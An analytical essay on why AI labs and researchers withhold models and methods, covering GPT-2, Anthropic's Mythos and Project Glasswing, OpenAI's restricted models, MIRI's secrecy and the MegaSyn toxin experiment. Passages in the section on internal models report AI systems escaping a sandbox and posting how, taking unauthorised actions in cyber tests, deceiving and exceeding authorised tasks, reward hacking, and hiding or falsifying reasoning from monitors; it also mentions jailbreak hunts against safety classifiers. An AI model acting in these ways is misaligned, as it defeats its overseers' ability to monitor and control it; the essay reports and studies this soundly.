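Misuse would also have been hard to detect. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the text written by the largest model. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one online post in a thousand came from GPT-2, then in 100,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag about 5,000 human posts. Roughly 98% of its alarms would be false. OpenAI estimated that a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Without one, investigators would have had to rely on criminals talking about their methods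 or leaving other traces.

Researchers at the time were lukewarm about the staged release. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had not been very useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. MIT Technology Review also quoted Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said OpenAI was creating a historical example of how to handle high-stakes research, which the field would one day need.

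Few developers followed this example in the next few years. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how the industry turned to testing models, adding safeguards and then releasing them, as OpenAI did when it offered GPT-3 through a hosted service. Staging a release gives a developer time only if the developer can keep the later stages secure. Stability AI tried staging in 2022, when it hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but Solaiman records that somebody leaked them after 12 days.

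### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic again withheld a model. It announced that Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that it would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards against the most dangerous uses. The model could find vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers can use) and write exploits (code that uses those flaws to attack). Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" that even the best human bug hunters would struggle to find.

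Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without detecting it. The biggest change was in writing exploits. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

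The company shared the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive work. The programme included 11 founding partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Once their credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. These prices were two and a half times what Anthropic later charged for Fable 5, the public model of the same class.

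Anthropic promised to try out new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model, then aim to make Mythos-class models widely available, though not Mythos Preview itself. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, Anthropic also promised a report within 90 days on how security practices should change.

The plan follows the logic of Shevlane and Dafoe's software example, since it gives defenders time to patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May, and that verifying, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. This limits the value of the head start, because a flaw remains just as useful to an attacker until it is patched. Organisations commonly take weeks or months to install a patch, and many schools, hospitals and utilities run old systems that no longer receive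 patches.

Restricted access also leaked. At least one group got into Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, without permission.

Another criticism was that a private company was deciding which infrastructure to defend first. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on Schneier on Security, raised this objection while accepting that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly. Most of the partners make widely used software, so an attacker who understands medical devices or industrial control systems might use such a model against products that no partner had checked. The essay therefore called for access for academic researchers and specialists in those fields. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 more organisations.

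### How the public got the model

The public waited nine weeks, until 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. The two are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lets users do different things with each.

In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they detect one, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too cautious, so they also catch harmless questions, but it said they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Partners using Mythos 5 got the model without the cybersecurity restrictions.

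Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round the safeguards on many different requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent such tricks entirely and hoped to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch them in time.

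The classifiers also screen for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic says it worries that the copy might lack safeguards, but the filter also protects its business.

OpenAI had staged GPT-2 by size, whereas Anthropic staged Mythos by user and by type of request. The second method has an advantage because Anthropic hosts the model and can tighten the filters later, though it can also loosen them. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was open to everyone while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. Anthropic said the new safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted that this came shortly before the company was expected to file for its stock-market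 listing. The timing may suggest a commercial motive, although Anthropic had said in June that it would reduce false alarms as soon as it could.

By October, restricted access had become a regular service. Anthropic announced that security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access, and the Glasswing partners moved into one of them.

### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI made similar decisions that spring. Within about a week of the Mythos announcement, it said it would not release GPT-5.4-Cyber to the general public and offered the model instead through Trusted Access for Cyber, an existing programme for vetted defenders. Nature's *Too dangerous to release* reported that a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, soon followed on the same terms, and that OpenAI was unclear about whether the public would ever get either model.

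It also restricted GPT-Rosalind. *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites that model and Mythos as examples of companies limiting access because of dual-use risks in fields such as cybersecurity and biology.

The case for a head start is weaker in biology. Just Security's article argues that the Glasswing approach suits cyber risks unusually well, because a tool that finds flaws helps defenders patch them almost as readily as it helps attackers exploit them. Nobody can patch the human body against a new virus in the same way, so a delay helps less unless somebody uses it to prepare vaccines, treatments or better safeguards.

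### Is "too dangerous to release" marketing?

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. Simon Willison, a developer quoted by The Decoder, called this "a great way to build buzz around a new model", but expected that Anthropic's caution was justified. Calling such a warning hype implies both that the company exaggerated the danger and that it benefited from announcing it. These claims need separate evidence, because a company can also benefit from an accurate warning.

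The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) provides the best independent evidence on the danger. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

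These results are limited because the simulated networks were small and undefended, and the attacker started with a foothold inside. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* stressed that the model could not reliably attack well-protected networks on its own. UC Today reported that the model was broadly comparable to rivals such as GPT-5.4 on easier single tasks. The improvement showed in long sequences of actions, which matter more to a real attacker than isolated puzzles do.

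OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched the version of Mythos that Anthropic first announced. When the AI Security Institute tested again in May, GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 and became the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower". With only ten attempts each, chance could account for the difference between 3 and 6. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts how sceptics emphasised that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos.

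The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use, which weakens the claim that only Mythos could do such things. The result is weaker evidence about discovery, because Anthropic had already described the flaws, and finding a known flaw is easier than finding one that nobody suspects. Anthropic also did not publish how often the model raised a false alarm, which outsiders would need to know. It said that contractors had agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but this does not show how many worthless reports the model produced in total.

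Maintainers of open-source software noticed a change too. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong until about a month earlier, when "the world switched". Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on them. Their experience supports the view that AI had become good at finding flaws, but it is not evidence about Mythos in particular, since other models probably produced many of the reports.

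The danger was therefore real, but Anthropic's lead was short. Anthropic certainly got publicity, but it gave away a lot of computing and delayed sales to get it. Critics have mostly overlooked another possible motive, which is limited computing capacity. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic limited its use on subscription plans because it was unsure it had enough capacity. A company in that position loses less by restricting an expensive model than it appears to, so the restriction probably cost Anthropic less than the lost sales suggest. This doesn't show that the safety reason was insincere.

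### Delays the US government wanted

Some of the delays in 2026 were involuntary. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone.

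According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The company considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. On 30 June it announced, in a message reproduced by Willison (2026), that the department had lifted the controls. It began to restore access the next day. The 18 days of controls should not count as restraint, because Anthropic was obeying an order it disagreed with.

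OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a less clear case. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that the government had asked for a gradual release because of security concerns. OpenAI agreed to begin with a small group of business customers, and the administration would reportedly approve each one. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it is hard to call its agreement voluntary when the government had just forced a competitor's best models offline.

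Officials may also have slowed Project Glasswing. Just Security's article mentions reports that the administration was resisting Anthropic's plan to add 70 organisations. If those reports are right, the government was partly responsible for the narrow access that critics blamed on the company.

The marketing charge also applies to these delays. Werd I/O's *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* called them a coup for the industry, since a product that the government considers too dangerous for the public will look very valuable when it goes on sale. The same post raised the concern that officials could use a pause to influence how models describe the world. It offered no evidence that they had done so with GPT-5.6 or Fable 5, but a government that approves customers one by one gains leverage over the developer.

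### Models that stayed inside the company

Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. OpenAI had delayed the earlier GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability.

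Scientists who commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of the halt. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate whether to sell it. He also noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices.

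This case is harder to dismiss as marketing, because telling customers that a model exceeds its instructions is poor advertising. But an agent that oversteps its authority and misreports its work is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about its customers might have made the same decision.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had an internal model, "Model 2", that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many of the company's own tasks. It had no plans to release the model. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). By that account, the company did not hold Model 2 back out of caution.

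Although outsiders could not use Model 2, Anthropic's employees used it heavily for programming, for work by AI agents and for generating data. The company therefore got the benefit of the model and took on whatever risks came with running it. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

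### Should the best models stay internal?

By November some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release the strongest models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough. Some people wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

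The sources gave technical reasons. During reinforcement learning, a more capable model gets better at earning its rewards by cheating, sometimes by getting around a safeguard. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", after which many current methods would stop working.

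The two dozen sources, though many for a news story, are not a representative sample of the staff, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Mills wrote that "many" employees held this view, but outsiders can't tell whether that means a tenth of them or most. Still, senior people have publicly expressed similar concerns. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

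OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson cited a recent model whose initial training Anthropic had delayed to improve security.

Some evidence supports Anthropic's point about internal models. During internal use, an early version of Mythos Preview broke out of its closed environment, reached the internet and posted details of how it had done so. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

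As a compromise, some people favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and offering outsiders products built on them for business, science or mathematics. This would make misuse and copying harder. But only a few companies would have direct access to the most capable systems, and outside researchers could not examine the models whose safety the companies' own employees doubt.

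## Which methods do AI labs and institutes keep to themselves?

Keeping a training method secret costs a company less than delaying a model, because the company can go on selling the model. Outsiders also find this secrecy harder to interpret than a delay. Since 2018, several developers and institutes have stated what they will not publish. They often give similar reasons, although one was a nonprofit with nothing to sell and others compete for the same customers.

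### OpenAI's forecast

In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI said that it was publishing most of its research. It expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this, and expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. It did not mention protecting itself from competitors as a reason for publishing less.

OpenAI feared that developers close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would race each other and skip safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping, which would presumably have included sharing methods. But OpenAI also wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, and a company that needs to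 stay ahead has a reason to keep its methods secret even when publishing them would be safe.

### MIRI closes its doors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, went much further that November. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* (2018) that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called it the most extreme reaction yet from AI researchers worried about how others might use their work.

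Soares described much of MIRI's alignment work as "deconfusion", or finding concepts clear enough to think about the problem at all. He could not tell in advance whether these concepts would also help people build more powerful systems.

Soares favoured "potentially very long delays" before MIRI shared its alignment insights, because nobody could say whether a new idea would lead to more capable AI. Some insights might be like interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound so that a programmer knows how large the error could be. This makes the calculation more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's insights were like this, the institute should spread them as widely as possible. But some might be like probability theory, which researchers relied on to discover modern machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without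 thinking much about it. An insight of that sort might lead to more capable AI five or ten years later.

He admitted that this argument is weaker if AGI is close, because new concepts would have little time to influence capabilities work. Some of his colleagues thought AGI might well be close, but he did not want a policy that was safe only if they were right.

Soares's other reasons were about productivity, and would favour a private workplace even if the research were harmless. Researchers had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be unsafe to share, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. They could also spend less time writing for outsiders. Soares compared MIRI's unfinished work to the physicist Michael Faraday's journals, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced the ideas to a few equations. The evidence for these productivity gains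 was thin, because it came from the researchers' own impressions.

MIRI expected the policy to make recruits harder to attract and evaluate, deprive it of feedback from outside scientists, give donors less to judge, and impose the social and practical burdens of secrecy. Its work would also no longer speed up research elsewhere, although Soares was not very worried about that. He hoped to offset some of the recruitment problem but expected MIRI to bear most of the other drawbacks in full.

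Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project had sought a new basis, other than gradient descent, for building AI that people could align. Gradient descent is the method of repeated small corrections that developers use to train neural networks. Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

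That judgment was only about the research, but secrecy also made the failure less useful, because outsiders could not help decide among Soares's three explanations or learn which approaches to avoid. The forum post *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complained that in some areas, nobody really knew what MIRI had tried or how it had turned out.

The effect on funding is less clear. MIRI received more than $6 million in 2020, about $4.4 million of it from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, and held no formal winter fundraiser. An institute can keep secrets more easily when a few large donors trust it than when it must persuade strangers. A reader commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* made this distinction and called MIRI's secrecy a poor way to raise money from the public. The reader asked MIRI to say at least how many hours its most dangerous projects had taken and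 whether they were still running.

A MIRI employee said the institute published no exhaustive lists of its outputs and budget because it wanted to be free to try unusual projects without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI. The employee also said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet, although it had produced "(essentially) nothing". Without seeing the research, a donor cannot judge whether the push was a good bet that failed or a bad bet.

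By 2024, MIRI had changed direction and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, so it had to persuade people who would never see its private work. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute said that it expected policy and communications to take priority over research, and that it was expanding its research team partly to communicate results better.

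### Labels at Conjecture

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, chose a system of labels. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers information that could bring AGI sooner by making other developers more capable. The company assumed that some employees would produce such information, because people studying alignment also discover ways to improve AI systems.

Staff at the company mark every internal project as secret, private or public. They may discuss a secret project only with selected individuals and a private one only with selected groups. They may discuss a public project with anyone, but are still asked to use discretion.

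With labels, employees don't have to judge how dangerous each conversation is. Labels work only if somebody can recognise a hazardous project early enough, which Soares thought was very hard for the kind of research MIRI did. They also restrict what colleagues tell one another, so Conjecture was worried about more than published papers. We can't infer much about its motives from this, because firms with trade secrets also limit which employees know them.

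### Two reasons in 2023

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic said it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. This research included work on making language models more efficient and improving reinforcement learning. The document divided Anthropic's other projects into "alignment capabilities," which developed ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science," which examined whether those methods worked.

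Anthropic also said that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. One reader of a forum copy of the statement, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, commented that Claude still seemed to have been ahead of the public models when Anthropic released it. An employee had told the reader that the company wanted to stay near the front in capabilities, but not at the very front, to avoid encouraging a race. The reader suggested that both accounts could be true if Claude was behind models that other companies had not yet released.

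A larger difficulty is that Anthropic kept using the methods it withheld. Not publishing them could slow other developers and perhaps the whole field, but it did not slow Anthropic, so a policy meant to restrain progress also gave the company a lead. MIRI could not profit this way because it had no product.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used, how OpenAI assembled the training data, and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. In its 2018 Charter, it had predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, but had not given competition as a reason.

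OpenAI did not say which reason, competition or safety, applied to which detail. Knowing a model's size helps a rival estimate the cost of catching up but does little for a fraudster. A detailed training method could help both a rival and a group that planned to build a similar model without safeguards. Safety can therefore explain withholding some of the details, but it is a weak explanation for withholding all of them, unless OpenAI thought that helping any competitor was itself unsafe.

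### DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, long proud of its publications, had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the story, which drew on seven current and former DeepMind research scientists. They described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. "Strategic" papers about generative AI had to wait six months before publication. According to two people with knowledge of the matter, researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

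Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to share papers with innovations that competitors could use and papers that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017, and other companies, including OpenAI, then built their products on it.

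These reported motives are commercial. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the scientists also say the company wanted to protect its edge, and neither account mentions misuse as a reason. The reluctance to embarrass Gemini is the most revealing detail, because a paper showing that a model performs badly may contain no method worth copying. Withholding such a paper protects the product's reputation but deprives customers and safety researchers of information they could have used.

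All of this comes from unnamed scientists, some of whom had left the company, and researchers who cannot publish have reasons to resent the rules. But the scientists give specific details, and the behaviour they describe is what one would expect of a company that had watched others profit from its discoveries.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing projects as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Her prediction goes beyond the evidence, since the reported embargo covered generative AI, and a scientific tool like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might not have counted as "strategic". Her broader worry that smaller research groups would learn less from DeepMind follows more directly from the rules the scientists described.

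### The research behind Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic kept a method secret while making a claim about safety. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview, it published a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic had combined scores from many tests into one index of capability, adapting a method from the research group Epoch AI. The index had risen steadily from one model to the next, but with Mythos Preview the rise became 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on where Anthropic placed the start of the new trend.

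Anthropic's safety policy requires it to watch for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one. If earlier Claude models had produced the improvement, that could have been the beginning of a feedback loop. Anthropic concluded that people had produced it. Those involved confirmed in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time.

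Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support publicly, because the details were "research-sensitive". It gave external reviewers "additional detail" but did not say what. It said METR and Epoch AI had tested the model before release, but not what either had learned about the advance. Readers of the system card therefore have to trust Anthropic on the central point.

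Anthropic did have arguments that do not depend on the secret. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It also followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own, and found that they were smaller than first thought, or different in kind. Anthropic based its overall judgment mainly on daily use, in which the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers.

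Outsiders disputed parts of this. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that making staff four times as productive would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. That is close to the doubling that concerns Anthropic. Anthropic thought a doubling would require about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. The post does not settle which calculation is right.

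It also offers a simpler explanation for the improvement: Anthropic may have trained a larger model with more computing power. A leak had suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new and larger class of model, and the next model Anthropic announced, Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend. A one-off increase in size would fit both. If so, the withheld research might account for only part of the improvement, but outsiders cannot work out how much without the details.

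Anthropic redacted passages of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. In a footnote, it gives intellectual property as the reason for one redaction. Anthropic's technical employees and an internal team that stress-tests the report can read the full text. Anthropic said it would also show the full text to some external reviewers and ask all reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

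Readers know which motive to consider when they see a label like "intellectual property", but "research-sensitive" could refer to either motive. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November estimate were ambiguous in the same way.

### When safety research also makes AI more capable

Anthropic's rule depends on separating capabilities work from safety work. The best-known dispute about this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This can make a model more honest and less likely to help with something harmful, but it also makes the model better at following instructions, and so easier to sell.

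AI safety researchers have long argued about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) counts as safety research. Anthropic maintained that it did. Later safety methods had grown out of it, including Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from another model's feedback based on written principles. A model that is more honest and easier to correct can also help people with alignment research. And developers have a financial reason to invest in alignment if it makes their products more valuable.

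That last argument also supports the opposite conclusion, because a company that earns more from a well-behaved model has more money, and more reason, to train a stronger one. Whether RLHF did more good than harm depends partly on what would have happened without it, which nobody can test. If developers would soon have found another way to make language models useful, RLHF did little to speed up development and made the resulting products safer. If the models would have remained as hard to steer as GPT-2, RLHF may have started the race to build stronger models years earlier.

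Withholding RLHF would have been a strange compromise, because its inventor would have kept a commercial advantage while rivals trained models that were harder to control. For a method like this, the decision whether to develop it matters more than the later decision whether to publish it.

Whether to publish is a harder question in interpretability, where researchers try to work out what a neural network is doing internally. They hope this will help them detect, for example, a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Anthropic reported finding a mechanism behind much of a language model's ability to learn from material in its prompt. Both someone checking a model for hidden behaviour and an engineer trying to design a network that learns better would want to know about such a mechanism.

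The three policies treat interpretability findings differently. Anthropic classes interpretability as alignment science, so its rule against publishing capabilities work does not cover it. MIRI would have kept an interpretability result private until somebody made a case for releasing it. At Conjecture, whether the result could be shared would depend on the project's label.

People who favour secrecy can point out that far more researchers work on making AI capable than on making it safe, so capabilities researchers may gain more from any shared insight. The case for publishing is that a way of inspecting models protects people only if many developers use it, and that outsiders need to test whether it works. Publishing seems the better default for tools that detect bad behaviour, because they improve safety directly, while any gain in capability is speculative. The case for publishing is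 weaker when a finding also shows how to train a stronger model at lower cost. Soares would object that researchers often cannot tell which kind of finding they have, and he may be right about the most basic research.

### A test of motives

Four questions help to tell safety motives from commercial ones:

| Question | An answer that suggests safety | An answer that suggests business |
|---|---|---|
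| What does the organisation withhold? | Details that would help someone to do harm, while it publishes its safety findings | Whatever rivals could use, and results that make its product look bad |
| From whom? | People likely to misuse the work, while careful researchers get access, even at rival companies | Competitors, however careful they are |
| For how long? | Until a defence exists or the danger has passed | Until the lead has lost its value |
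| What does it cost the organisation? | Money, staff, credit or its own use of the work | Little, or less than it gains |

The question about cost is usually the most informative, since a company can easily find a safety reason for something it already wanted to do. The first question alone is enough to place DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish papers that made Gemini look bad in the business column. MIRI's 2018 policy and the research behind Mythos Preview are less obvious cases.

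MIRI withheld most of its results from almost everyone, including outside researchers working on the same problems, whose help it wanted. It set no release date but left open the possibility of sharing findings with trusted groups. It expected to lose recruits, feedback and donations, and had no product sales to make up for them. A commercial motive is therefore implausible, and its fear of speeding up AI looks sincere. The policy may still have been unwise, since it covered harmless results by default and spared staff from having to explain unfinished work to sceptics, a benefit they openly welcomed.

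Anthropic withheld a way to build better models, which is the information a rival would most like to have. It told reviewers more than it told the public, but named no date or condition for telling anyone else. The secrecy preserved its lead but left it unable to publicly support its claim that AI had not caused the improvement. The system card gives no sign that Anthropic stopped using the method. These facts fit the company's stated 2023 aim of not speeding up the field, but they fit ordinary trade secrecy at least as well. The secret should not count as evidence of restraint unless Anthropic does something a purely commercial company would not, such as sharing the method with safety researchers at a rival or suspending its own use until outsiders have examined it.

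The test works better on single decisions than on whole companies. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale in the same month that it withheld the method, delaying sales it could have made. Safety is therefore a much stronger explanation for withholding the model than for withholding the research behind it.

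## What do researchers who combine AI and biology leave out?

Researchers who apply AI to biology and chemistry have withheld methods, removed viruses from training data and left sensitive files with an outside custodian. They fear a specific harm, which is that someone might use their work to make a pathogen or a poison. This makes their motives easier to judge than those of the large AI companies, because outsiders can ask whether the missing part would help someone do that and whether the researchers published everything else.

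Biologists were also used to asking such questions. *One Study, Two Paths* traces the usual definition of dual-use research to the Fink Report, which the US National Research Council published in 2004. Journals had already gone through a dispute over research on H5N1 influenza. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) lists several points at which someone can stop a dangerous project: a funder can reject the proposal, a biosafety committee can examine the protocol, a journal can halt the paper, and a company that makes DNA to order can screen its orders. These checks can miss dangerous AI work, since the dangerous ability may be in a model's weights or a private dataset that no committee sees.

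Many of the researchers work at universities or nonprofit institutes and have little to sell, though the best-known case comes from a drug company.

### A drug-discovery model turned towards poisons

In 2020, Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference on how new science affects the bans on chemical and biological weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, of Raleigh, North Carolina, to speak about how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's researchers later wrote that the thought of such misuse "had never previously struck us".

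Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins's software, MegaSyn, normally avoids molecules it predicts will be toxic. As a thought experiment, they made it favour toxic ones. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than VX. Nobody made any of them. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina said the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

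Urbina, Ekins and two arms-control specialists published a commentary on the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They reported the change of aim, the number of molecules, the time it took and the range of predicted toxicity. They withheld the details of the method from publication but showed them to the journal's reviewers. According to slides by Ekins in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against such weapons, approved the text before submission, and the editor and reviewers then cut more details.

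The team had also stopped the research early. Urbina and Ekins wondered whether running the program had already been unethical, and decided not to narrow down the results by computer or test any of the molecules. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, agreed that they were obliged to stop once they had shown a potential threat.

The researchers said they had gone "as close as we dared" and "still crossed a grey moral boundary". They published because they wanted others in drug discovery to take the risk seriously. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), they called their experience "a wake-up call" and pointed out that machine-learning researchers are neither trained nor required to consider misuse. They recommended that developers offer such models through a controlled online service and share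 code and data only on request.

In Bostrom's terms, they reduced the data hazard but accepted an idea hazard and an attention hazard. Whether that was a good choice depends on how obvious the idea already was. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) argued that almost anyone in computational drug design knew that a model built to avoid toxicity could be made to select for it. If so, a skilled chemist learned little from the commentary, but withholding the details also did little to stop such a chemist, since MegaSyn resembles software that anyone can download.

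He also thought the authors had exaggerated the danger. A weapon has to be practical to make, store and use, and the software does not assess this. Governments willing to break the law also already have effective chemical weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University made a similar point to Scientific American, saying past weapons programmes showed that what seems possible in theory often fails in practice. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022), Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues at Spiez Laboratory agreed that known weapons would be easier to make than new ones, but still wanted researchers to watch the technology.

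These critics are right that the experiment did not produce a usable weapon. But the team had deliberately refused to collect the evidence they found missing. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of cancer-drug design, usefully separates how easily someone could redirect a drug-discovery model, which the experiment showed, from whether the molecules were as toxic as predicted, which it left open.

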